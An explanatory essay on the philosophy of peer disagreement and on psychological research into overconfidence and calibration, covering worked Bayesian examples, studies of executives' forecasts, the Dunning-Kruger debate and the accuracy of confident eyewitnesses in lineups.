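# Human overconfidence and the case for standing firm in disagreement

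## What does it mean to stand firm, and what does it mean to be miscalibrated?

Peer disagreement occurs when two people who know they are about equally likely to answer a question correctly give different answers. Ancient sceptics treated disagreement as a reason to suspend judgment, but philosophers have debated it in detail only since the start of this century. They ask how much less confident each person should become, if at all. Psychologists, mostly without reference to that debate, have measured how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Their research bears on the debate because people deciding whether to give way usually consider, among other things, how confident they feel.

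The standard example comes from the philosopher Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends at dinner agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is 43 dollars, the other that it is 45. They have divided many bills together and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and each felt as sure as usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should now give 43 and 45 roughly equal credence (degree of confidence). Even his opponents mostly agree that she should become much less sure of 43, but they dispute how widely this conclusion applies beyond mental arithmetic.

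### The rival views

Writers use "peer" in two senses. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007), a person counts a friend as a peer if she thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed. Elga's sense is easier to connect with psychology, because researchers can count how often someone is right but have no comparable way to measure thoughtfulness. In this sense, an epistemic peer is someone whom a person judged, before the dispute, to be about as likely as herself to be right on the question.

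On the **equal weight view**, a peer's judgment deserves the same weight as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) breaks this into three claims. First, a peer's dissent is a reason to think oneself mistaken. Second, that reason is as strong as the reason one's own opinion gives for thinking oneself right. Third, any ground for discounting the peer must be independent of the disagreement. So the diner may discount her friend's answer because he is drunk, but not because it differs from her own answer of 43 dollars.

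People find the view attractive because the situation looks symmetrical. Christensen compares it with two watches of the same make and age, both with good records, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Nobody thinks her own watch is the accurate one because she is wearing it. Elga supports the view by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after enough races she should be extremely confident that she is the better judge, even though she has learned only that they disagree a lot. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that she should be 50% confident each time.

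**Conciliationism**, the family of views that includes the equal weight view, holds that learning of a peer's disagreement requires some move towards the peer's opinion. In weaker forms, the move may stop short of halfway. Elga calls one such position the extra weight view, on which a person gives her own assessment somewhat more weight than a peer's. The view is appealing because it lets someone with 99 peers listen to them without reducing her own careful thinking to one vote in a hundred. But the horse-race argument is aimed directly at this view, and a defender has to explain why the extra weight does not accumulate as Elga describes. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, says that conciliationists share a modesty about their own handling of evidence. A peer's dissent gives a person some reason to suspect she has made a mistake, and that suspicion can be reasonable even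 when she hasn't.

Conciliating differs from averaging. In a note to *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines reaching a credence of 0.92 and then learning that a peer has independently reached 0.91. Averaging would lower his credence slightly, but he should become more confident, because the peer's result makes it less likely that he made a mistake.

A **steadfast norm** permits a person to keep her belief, at the same or nearly the same confidence, when a peer disagrees. Kelly's thesis is that once someone has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence and arguments, the mere fact of a peer's strong dissent does not tend to make it irrational for her to go on believing as she did. Part of the attraction is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "the courage of your convictions". The rest is fear of the alternative. Equally able people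 disagree about nearly everything of interest in politics, morals and philosophy, and a rule that required suspension of judgment in every such case would leave very few convictions standing. (Elga denies that his view has this result: on tangled questions such as abortion, he argues, people rarely count their opponents as peers in the first place.)

Steadfast philosophers give different reasons why a person may keep their belief when someone disagrees. Some appeal to an insight that the person has but cannot communicate. Others hold that a belief should follow the original evidence, and that someone else's opinion about that evidence adds nothing to it. On a related position, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, the person who assessed the evidence correctly may keep their belief, while the one who misread it should revise theirs.

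According to Christensen, the main division is over whether I may use my own reasoning about the disputed matter when I assess the credentials of someone who disagrees with me. If I may, that reasoning will often show my opponent to be wrong, and I can stand firm. Conciliationists say I may not, because doing so begs the question. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) recounts how critics have since attacked their view, with one publishing an "obituary" for it and another declaring that there is "no hope" for it. One of the more awkward objections is that the view undermines itself, because a conciliationist who respects colleagues who favour standing firm ought to lose confidence in conciliationism. Justin defends the view by separating what is special to disagreement from a more general problem about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliably one has judged a question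 rather than about the question itself. He thinks it is still open whether such evidence should change a person's opinion on the original question. If it should, he argues, conciliationism probably follows.

Research on overconfidence supplies higher-order evidence in bulk, and it concerns everybody, including people with whom no one happens to be disagreeing.

### Calibration and discrimination

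**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers at that confidence. A calibrated person who says "80%" on a hundred questions gets about eighty of them right. **Discrimination** is how well a person's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. A person can have either without the other. In the invented example below, three people each answer 200 questions and get 150 right.

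| | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% on 100 questions, 55% on the other 100 | 95 and 55 | 0.148 |
| Omar | 100% on 100 questions, 90% on the other 100 | 95 and 55 | 0.210 |
| Lena | 75% on all 200 | 150 | 0.188 |

Omar discriminates exactly as well as Ruth. He is much more likely to be right when he sounds surer, so a listener who knew his habits could learn a great deal from whether he said "100%" or "90%". But he is badly calibrated, because his confidence averages 95% and he is right 75% of the time. Lena is perfectly calibrated, though her confidence doesn't help a listener tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

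The last column gives the **Brier score**, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the average sharply. Someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25, however many answers are right.

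For a group of answers given at the same confidence, the score is the share right times the share wrong, plus the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the share right. The squared gap is the part due to miscalibration. On Omar's "90%" answers it is 0.35 squared, or about 0.12, which is most of the reason he scores worse than Lena, who cannot discriminate at all. His fault is easier to repair than hers, which no relabelling of her forecasts would fix. Anyone who knew Omar's record could read his "100%" as 95% and his "90%" as 55%, and would then have Ruth's forecasts.

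### Three kinds of overconfidence

Omar is overconfident in an everyday sense, but psychologists have used the word to mean at least three things. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them with examples from a quiz.

**Overestimation** is believing that one performed better than one did. For example, a student might believe he got five of ten questions right when he got three.

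**Overplacement** is overestimating how well one compares with other people. For example, a student might guess that she got the best score in the class when half the class did better.

**Overprecision** is being more certain that one's beliefs are accurate than is warranted. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

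Overestimating one's performance and being too sure of what one knows are easy to confuse, and the most common kind of experiment on overconfidence can't separate them. Participants choose between two answers (absinthe is a liqueur, or a precious stone) and then state how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. Someone who says 95% too often is making both errors at once. Moore and Healy counted about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence as examining overestimation, and roughly three quarters of those used this item-by-item method.

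In a dispute, overplacement makes a person misjudge who counts as a peer, so she dismisses an equal as an inferior. If she is too confident in a particular answer, she starts revising from a level of confidence that is too high.

### One dispute, two levels of reliability

Suppose Nora is 95% sure of her answer to a question with two possible answers. Paul, who is right 75% of the time on such questions, gives the other answer. How sure should she now be?

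Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a degree of belief on new evidence, settles the matter once we make an assumption: that the two err independently, so that Paul has a 25% chance of being wrong whether or not Nora is right. If Nora is right, Paul disagrees only by being wrong, which has a chance of 0.25. If she is wrong, he disagrees by being right, which has a chance of 0.75. Her new confidence should therefore be

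(0.95 × 0.25) ÷ (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) = 0.2375 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 0.86.

Her confidence should fall from 95% to about 86%. This is a modest concession, and she still has good reason to back her own answer.

The calculation assumes that when Nora feels 95% sure, she is right 95% of the time. Suppose she is actually right only 75% of the time. Replacing 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.05 with 0.25 makes the two products equal, and the result is 50%, so she should have no opinion about which of them is right.

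If Nora feels 95% sure of each of her answers to 400 questions and is calibrated, she gets 380 right and 20 wrong. Paul contradicts 95 of her right answers and 15 of her wrong ones, so she is right in 95 of their 110 disagreements. If she is right only 75% of the time, she gets 300 right and 100 wrong. Paul then contradicts 75 of each, so she is right in half of their disagreements.

The 86% figure assumes that Nora's and Paul's errors are independent, but people who learned from the same textbook tend to make the same mistakes. If the calibrated Nora and Paul are both wrong on 12 of the 400 questions, instead of the 5 expected under independence, she is right in 88 of their 96 disagreements, and her confidence after a disagreement should be about 92%. The 50% figure doesn't depend on independence, because two equally reliable people are each right in half of their disagreements however much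 their errors overlap.

Standing firm also harms Nora's accuracy much more if she is overconfident than if she is calibrated. If the calibrated Nora ignores Paul and stays at 95%, her Brier score on the disputed questions is about 0.125, only slightly worse than the 0.118 she would get by moving to 86%. If the overconfident Nora stays at 95%, she scores about 0.45, against 0.25 for moving to 50%. If she applies Bayes' rule to the 95% she feels, she moves only to 86% and scores about 0.38. Starting from an overconfident figure therefore reduces accuracy even for someone who revises it, and reduces it most for someone who does not revise at all.

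Elga's version of the equal weight view allows both answers, because it does not require people to go to 50% in every dispute. On his view, a person's confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. He expressly includes how confident each party felt among the circumstances that define the kind. If Nora's answers were right 95% of the time when she felt 95% sure, and she knew nothing comparable about Paul's, she could have said beforehand that she would probably be right in such disputes. If Paul had felt equally sure, with an equally good record at that level of confidence, neither would have had the advantage. So even the most demanding of the rival views lets a person rely on her confidence to the extent that it indicates she is right.

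Christensen thinks that high confidence is often a reason to stand firm, because a highly confident person typically has good reason to believe that her opinion rests on reliable reasoning. But he does not think confidence is enough by itself. In one of his examples, a man is 99.9999% sure that his friend's ticket has lost a million-ticket lottery. He adds up the numbers on it in his head and finds no match, but she does the same sum and announces that she has won. Unless she is joking, he should become much less confident, because they now disagree only about a piece of mental addition that each of them has done. By contrast, if a friend says that each diner's share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other diner can keep her own answer. She has checked it in a way that hardly ever fails, and her friend evidently has not.

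A steadfast norm can require people to stand firm only when their confidence is justified. That may well correctly describe who is in the right. The calibrated Nora meets this condition, or comes close, and the overconfident Nora does not. But both feel 95% sure, and the person applying the norm can consult only the confidence she has. The right-reasons view has the same difficulty, since someone who has misread the evidence will ordinarily think she has read it correctly. A norm can be true even if people misapply it, and a defender of steadfastness may be content with that. But anyone who wants guidance from the norm needs another way to find out which Nora she is. She might consider what she knows of her own alertness and sincerity, which is the personal-information defence, or set her confidence by the expected reliability of her judgment, as calibrationists recommend. How badly she needs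 either depends on how common it is for people who feel 95% sure to be right only 75% of the time, which has to be measured.

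## How overconfident are people, and how much of it is real?

Psychologists have found gaps between confidence and accuracy nearly as wide as that of the fictional Nora, who feels 95% sure and is right 75% of the time. Adams and Adams reported in 1960 that people who were 100% certain how to spell a word got it right about 80% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed studies of this kind for a US defence research programme in *Calibration of Probabilities*, and later extended the review to 1980. In one series of true-or-false questions on general knowledge, people were overconfident at every level of confidence, and were wrong 20% of the time when they claimed to be 100% certain.

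Trivia questions may be a poor guide to how people judge matters they know well, and much of the early research used students. Studies of professionals have had more mixed results.

### Executives, doctors and weather forecasters

*Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, analysed 40 quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return over the coming year on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If the executives were calibrated, the return would land between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts.

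This number is uncertain, partly because only 5% to 8% of the people invited usually answered the survey, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. The forecasts are also far from independent, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return. A single crash can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. None of the 280 executives surveyed at the start of 2008 gave a range wide enough to include the fall that followed.

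But the crash can't explain most of the gap. In the least volatile quarters, the executives' ranges contained the actual return only 59% of the time. Their average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a working paper, added surveys up to 2017 and found that the executives had become worse calibrated. From late 2011, their ranges contained the actual return 24.0% of the time. Their average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so their mistake was setting ranges that were too narrow (overprecision), not being too hopeful about the market.

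Many executives answered repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could also check whether the executives learned from their misses. After a miss, executives widened their next range by only about 2 points, from a starting width of about 12. The first miss had the largest effect, about 3 points, and by the ninth the researchers could detect no widening. The executives who were worst calibrated at the start also adjusted least.

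Weather forecasters do much better. The 1981 summary of the Lichtenstein review, which a blogger reposted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), calls them "quite well calibrated" and notes that they typically have several years' experience of stating probabilities. The usual explanation is that they get quick, indisputable feedback, since they find out the next day whether it rained. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on sixty days and it rains on 36 of them, she can see within a year or so that it rains only 60% of the time when she says 80%. An executive forecasting annual returns has to wait a year for each outcome and can blame a miss on an exceptional year.

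Doctors often get slow and incomplete feedback. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, studied an outpatient clinic where physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order one for every patient who had it. Suppose a doctor X-rays mainly patients with a certain symptom. She will find pneumonia among them and conclude that the symptom is a good sign of it, but she won't find out about the patients who had pneumonia without the symptom. The clinic's physicians favoured the signs associated with pneumonia in the cases they had caught, although other signs predicted the disease better across all cases.

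*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981), an earlier study by the same two researchers, examined how well physicians judge probabilities while treating patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians were miscalibrated, since they overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they could discriminate, responding sensibly to differences in how informative each symptom was.

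People often cite this result as evidence of overconfidence, which I think goes too fast.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia when only 10% of such patients have it. Her estimate is too high, which also means she is underconfident that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. Doctors also have reason to err on the high side, since a missed pneumonia usually does more harm than an unnecessary X-ray.

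A 1965 study by Oskamp is a better example of professional overconfidence. He gave clinical psychologists and psychology students a case history in instalments and asked them multiple-choice questions about the patient. As they read more, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy stayed below 30%. This is awkward for Kelly's version of the steadfast norm, which lets people stand firm once they have thoroughly scrutinised the evidence. Having more evidence to scrutinise made Oskamp's readers more confident but not noticeably more accurate.

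### Hard and easy questions

How overconfident people appear depends heavily on the task's difficulty. Their confidence usually exceeds their accuracy on hard questions and often falls short of it on easy ones, which psychologists call the **hard-easy effect**. The pattern reverses when people compare themselves with others. Most rate themselves above the median at easy tasks and below it at hard ones, such as juggling or riding a unicycle.

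Moore and Healy measured both patterns in one experiment. In it, 82 students took 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate estimates. In the table, the placement error is how far ahead of the other participant a student thought she was, minus how far ahead she really was.

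| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Error about own score | Placement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, the students thought they had done better than they had, but also thought they had done worse than other people. Moore and Healy explain both errors by what the students knew. After a quiz, a student has an imperfect impression of how she did and even less idea of how anyone else did. A sensible estimate therefore lies between what she expected beforehand and her impression afterwards:

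estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w on her prior expectation is larger when her impression is a poorer guide to the score she is estimating. Suppose she expected everyone to score 5, and her impression is that she scored 1. If the impression is a good guide to her own score, w might be 0.2, and she estimates 1.8. It is a poorer guide to other people's scores, because she may have been unlucky or weak on the topic. With w at 0.5, she estimates that they scored 3. If everyone in fact scored 1, she has overestimated her own score by 0.8 and placed herself 1.2 below people who did no better. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9 and her impression is that she did too, the same weights lead her to estimate 8.2 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her own score but still thinks she did better than they did.

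This matters for disagreement because a person can be overconfident about herself and still defer too much. Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time on some hard two-answer questions, but one of them thinks that she is right 70% of the time and that the other person is right 80% of the time. If they disagree and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives her about 37% confidence in her own answer, when she should have 50%. On easy questions, where people tend to overplace themselves, she makes the opposite mistake and stands firm too often.

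Overprecision didn't reverse in the same way. Moore and Healy used the probabilities each student gave to work out a range of scores that she was about 90% confident contained the true one. The true score fell inside that range 73.1% of the time, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. The ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time before a quiz and 85.6% just after it, when the students knew more.

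### How much of the gap is an artefact?

Some psychologists think the early studies made people look more overconfident than they are, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and picks the one with an international airport. If that rule works for 80% of the pairs she might come across, she can reasonably be 80% confident. But a researcher who likes surprising questions will choose too many pairs for which the rule fails. She may then get only 60% right and look overconfident because of the choice of questions.

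Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers should draw questions at random from a class that people know. Juslin reported in 1993 that people were well calibrated when he chose questions this way. Moore and Healy accept that random selection reduces overconfidence, but they explain it differently. They say a random sample includes some very easy questions, on which people underestimate themselves, and this offsets their overestimation on the hard ones.

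Random questions are the right test of whether people are biased in general, but the questions people dispute aren't a random sample. People disagree more often when a familiar rule fails, because someone who relies on the rule gets the answer wrong and someone who doesn't may get it right. Even the calibrated Nora, who was right on 95% of all her questions, was right on only 86% of those where Paul disagreed with her. So a good record on random questions doesn't justify the same confidence in a dispute.

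Noise can also produce apparent overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that if people know their own performance imperfectly, errors will pull their estimates of it towards the middle. The same kind of error affects stated confidence. Suppose a woman answers 1,200 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 400 of them, a 75% chance on another 400 and a 60% chance on the rest. She has no general tendency to be too sure, but she often misjudges which group a question belongs to. She reports the correct figure half the time, and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

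| Stated confidence | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 315 (79%) |
| 75% | 400 | 300 (75%) |
| 60% | 400 | 285 (71%) |

Suppose a person's average confidence is 75%, and she is right 75% of the time. She still looks overconfident when she says "90%" and underconfident when she says "60%". A researcher who reported only her most confident answers would wrongly conclude that she is overconfident overall.

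Juslin, Winman and Olsson raised two further problems in 2000. Researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so a set of questions on which people happen to do badly will tend to show overconfidence for that reason alone. And on a scale that runs from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can't report too low a number, so any error makes her look overconfident. When Juslin and his colleagues controlled for these problems, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

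These criticisms don't rule out overprecision. Nobody picked the S&P 500 as a trick question, and the executives had followed it for years. Random errors in the width of their ranges would have made some too wide and others too narrow, but on average the ranges were about a third as wide as they should have been. Moore and Healy note that some ways of asking for a range produce less overprecision than others, but none of those they review produces the opposite error.

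Even where noise explains the whole gap between confidence and accuracy, someone deciding whether to stand firm still has to correct for it. The woman in the example has no bias, but she is right only 79% of the time when she feels 90% sure. She should therefore use 79% in a dispute, whether or not a psychologist would call her overconfident.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In everyday arguments, people often accuse an opponent of being too incompetent to see his own incompetence. The idea goes back to Kruger and Dunning, who in 1999 tested students on logical reasoning, grammar and humour. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile (better than 12% of the group) but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well takes the same skills as judging whether one has done it well, so poor performers also lack the skills to see that they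 did badly.

If the people most likely to be wrong were also the least able to notice, that would be a problem for steadfast norms. But a weak link between self-assessment and performance can also make the worst performers overestimate themselves the most. Suppose people of average ability put themselves at the 65th percentile, and everyone else's estimate rises or falls from there by 3 points for every 10 points their real rank is above or below average. The bottom quarter, whose real average is about the 12th percentile, will put themselves at about the 54th. The top quarter, at about the 88th, will put themselves at about the 76th. The worst performers then overestimate themselves by about 41 points and the best underestimate themselves by about 11, even though everyone has the same insight into their own ability.

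McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, argue that most of the pattern arises in this way. They agree that the pattern is strong but deny that it shows any special lack of insight among poor performers. They add that researchers often exaggerate it by using the same test to sort people into groups and to check their self-assessments. Some people land in the bottom group through bad luck on the day, which makes their self-assessments look more inflated than they are. The pattern shrinks when researchers use separate tests, though it doesn't vanish.

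Dunning replied that people misjudge themselves whatever the cause. He also cited a large online study by Jansen and colleagues (2021), in which the data fitted a model where poor performers had less insight better than one where they didn't. McIntosh and Della Sala answer that the improvement was slight, and that the two models looked identical when Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quarters. McIntosh and Della Sala do expect that the poorest performers may often be worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but this would be a failure of discrimination, which needn't make anyone overconfident.

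In a 2020 study using intelligence tests, Gignac and Zajenkowski suggested that the Dunning-Kruger effect might be mainly a statistical artifact. Hiller objected in 2023 to how they had converted people's ratings of their own intelligence. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports a reanalysis using the conversion Hiller recommended that again found no evidence for the effect.

On this evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about insight. Dunning's reply still matters for disagreement, because someone who places himself at the 54th percentile when he is at the 12th will treat more skilled people as peers, whatever the reason for his mistake. But the critics' explanation implies that self-assessment is a weak guide for everyone, including the person who accuses someone else of overconfidence.

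### Can a rational person be predictably miscalibrated?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can be predictably miscalibrated. If so, a poor calibration score doesn't by itself show that someone has reasoned badly.

Suppose a woman picks one of two quiz books that look alike. She gets 60% of the questions right in one and 90% in the other, but she can't tell from the questions which book she has, so it is reasonable for her to be 75% confident throughout. She will be overconfident by 15 points if she picked the hard book and underconfident by 15 if she picked the easy one. Anyone who knew which book she had could predict her error, yet she has done nothing wrong. Similarly, the imaginary quiz-takers in Moore and Healy's model follow Bayes' rule and still overestimate their scores on hard quizzes.

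If this defence is right, a rational person's errors should roughly cancel over a fair mixture of hard and easy tests, as the woman's do over the two books, provided that their expectations about the mixture were reasonable. Moore and Healy's students fit this prediction when they estimated their own scores. Averaged over all three levels of difficulty, they overestimated by only about 0.2 of a point out of ten.

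The students fail on overprecision. Their ranges were too narrow on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, so the errors didn't cancel out. They remained too sure throughout all 18 rounds, even though they saw their results after each one. Surprise might excuse this only in the first few rounds, when they couldn't have known that some quizzes would be so hard.

The executives are harder to defend. Boutros and colleagues show that their small and shrinking adjustments broadly fit Bayes' rule if each executive began with a firm belief that the market doesn't move much. Someone who starts out that certain will treat each miss as a fluke. One could call this rational only in the sense that the executives revised their opinions consistently. Their starting belief conflicted with decades of freely available data. Since 1950, the middle 80% of annual returns has spanned about 40 percentage points.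 Dorst's point is therefore a good warning against inferring irrationality from every hard quiz, but a much weaker defence of the executives.

It also protects people only while they don't know what the researcher knows. Once the woman learns that she has the hard book, she can't reasonably stay at 75%. Someone who learns how often people are wrong when they feel certain is in a similar position, although her own record may be better or worse than average.

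## When does an eyewitness's certainty show that she is right?

Few eyewitnesses have picked strangers out of police lineups often enough to know how often they are right when they feel certain, so courts have to rely on what psychologists know about witnesses in general. Psychologists used to tell courts that a witness's confidence was a poor guide to her accuracy. Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024), in *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, surveyed 76 scientists and found that experts now see potential value in a witness's confidence, provided the police ask for it at the start and run the lineup properly.

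### Suspects and fillers

In a **lineup**, the police show a witness one suspect among several **fillers**, people the police know to be innocent. Most lineups today consist of six or more photographs. The witness can pick the suspect (a **suspect identification**), pick a filler, or pick nobody. In experiments, people watch a staged crime and then see a lineup that contains either the culprit or another innocent person in his place.

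When a witness mistakenly picks a filler, the police know at once that he is innocent and won't charge him. A jury needs to know how often witnesses who pick the suspect have picked the culprit. Researchers now calculate this by leaving out the filler choices, which raises the accuracy figure a good deal. The table uses data that Wixted and Mickes (2025) took from an experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells for their paper *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. It covers the 2,773 participants who saw six photographs at once, about half of whom had the culprit in their lineup.

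| Stated confidence | Picked anyone | Share right | Picked the suspect | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 801 | 33% | 327 | 80% |
| 70–80% | 382 | 57% | 239 | 92% |
| 90–100% | 483 | 86% | 423 | 98% |

Of the 483 people who were at least 90% confident, 414 picked the culprit and 69 picked someone innocent. Of those 69, 60 picked fillers and only nine picked an innocent suspect. The nine is an estimate. The culprit-free lineups had no designated suspect, so the researchers counted one in six of the choices from those lineups as picks of an innocent suspect.

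These confident witnesses were somewhat overconfident by the ordinary standard of calibration, since they picked the right person 86% of the time. They look more accurate to a court because most of their mistakes were picks of fillers, who are already known to be innocent. Someone who disagrees with a friend about a restaurant bill usually can't rule out most of the wrong answers in advance like this, so 86% is a fairer comparison than 98% for everyday disagreement.

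### Why the early studies looked discouraging

Psychologists in the 1970s measured the link between confidence and accuracy with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. They usually found values between 0 and 0.2. In 1995, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who had picked someone. This was a moderately strong link, but people kept citing it as evidence of a weak one. The American Psychological Association did so in a court brief as late as 2014.

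Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of a group say "70%" and half say "80%", and each half is right exactly that often. The correlation is only about 0.12, because the two halves differ so little in confidence. If half say "50%" and half say "100%", and are again perfectly calibrated, it rises to about 0.58. A juror who hears a witness say "80%" wants to know how often such witnesses are right, which the correlation does not measure.

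In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, the psychologists Wixted and Wells (2017) went back to the old experiments, but they could get the original data for only three of the 30. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy in those three was a modest 0.37. Still, among witnesses who picked the suspect, the most confident were right 97.0% of the time and the least confident 61.4%.

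### Pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells don't claim that confident witnesses are reliable however the police question them. They require five conditions, which they call pristine:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
4. The officer who runs the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect.
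5. The witness states her confidence as soon as she has made her choice.

The first two conditions make it likely that a witness who guesses will pick a filler rather than the suspect. If everyone in the lineup were a suspect, she would pick somebody the police could charge. If only the suspect fit the description she gave, she could pick him without remembering the culprit's face.

Wixted and Wells combined 15 experiments designed to meet these conditions, all using a 100-point confidence scale. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time, ranging from 94.2% to 99.7% across experiments. Those with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

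Confident witnesses are right much less often when the suspect stands out in the lineup. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time when only the suspect had that feature, and about 86% of the time when everyone in the lineup had it or the researchers covered it up. Even 86% is well below 97%, and Wixted and Wells see no obvious reason for the difference. In another experiment, the innocent suspect was a digitally altered photograph of the culprit, rather like the twin in the philosophers' "Tom Grabit" case. Confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time.

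The 97% figure also depends on how often lineups contain the culprit. In most of the experiments, half of them did, which gives about 33 correct confident identifications for every wrong one. By Bayes' rule, that ratio falls to about 18 to one, or 95%, if only 35% of lineups contain the culprit, and to less than four to one, or 79%, if only 10% do. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup. Such a policy makes every identification less trustworthy, however good the witness's memory is.

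### The Houston field study

People who watch a staged crime know that nobody will go to prison if they are wrong. Real witnesses may behave differently, but in a real case researchers don't know whether the suspect is guilty. Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* that researchers can't work out how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty without knowing what proportion of lineups contain a guilty suspect.

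The robbery division of the Houston Police Department ran 348 six-photo lineups for a field study in 2013. The suspect was a stranger to the witness, and the investigators didn't know which photograph was his. Witnesses who picked someone described their choice as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative".

The positive witnesses picked the suspect 71 times and a filler 17 times. The weakly tentative ones picked the suspect 15 times and a filler 54 times. That is barely better than guessing, which would pick the suspect one time in six.

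The filler choices also give a rough idea of how many of the 71 suspects were innocent. In a fair lineup with five fillers, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any single filler, or a fifth as often as they pick fillers overall. A fifth of 17 is between three and four, which would mean the positive witnesses were right about 95% of the time when they picked a suspect. If anything, this estimate is too low, because some of the 17 fillers probably came from lineups that contained the culprit and so had no innocent suspect to pick.

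The researchers also used a formal model, which assumes that each face matches the witness's memory to some degree and that the culprit's face usually matches best. In the model, the witness picks the best match if it is strong enough, and a stronger match makes her more confident. The researchers then looked for the values, including the proportion of lineups with a guilty suspect, that best reproduced the Houston counts. They estimated that only 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, and that highly confident witnesses who picked the suspect were right about 97% of the time.

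Wixted and Mickes tested this method on the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, where they knew what share of the lineups contained the culprit. They merged the lineups with and without him, as a field study has to, and used the method to estimate that share. The estimate was 45% for photographs shown all at once, against a true figure of 50%, and 60% for photographs shown one at a time, against a true figure of 61%.

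But the method assumes that the lineups were fair. Wells himself, with Steblay in 2020, worried that the Houston lineups may have been biased against innocent suspects, and Fitzgerald and colleagues later raised the same concern. If the police chose a suspect because he looked like a published photograph of the robber, witnesses might confidently pick him when he was innocent. The method would then count many of their mistakes as correct identifications.

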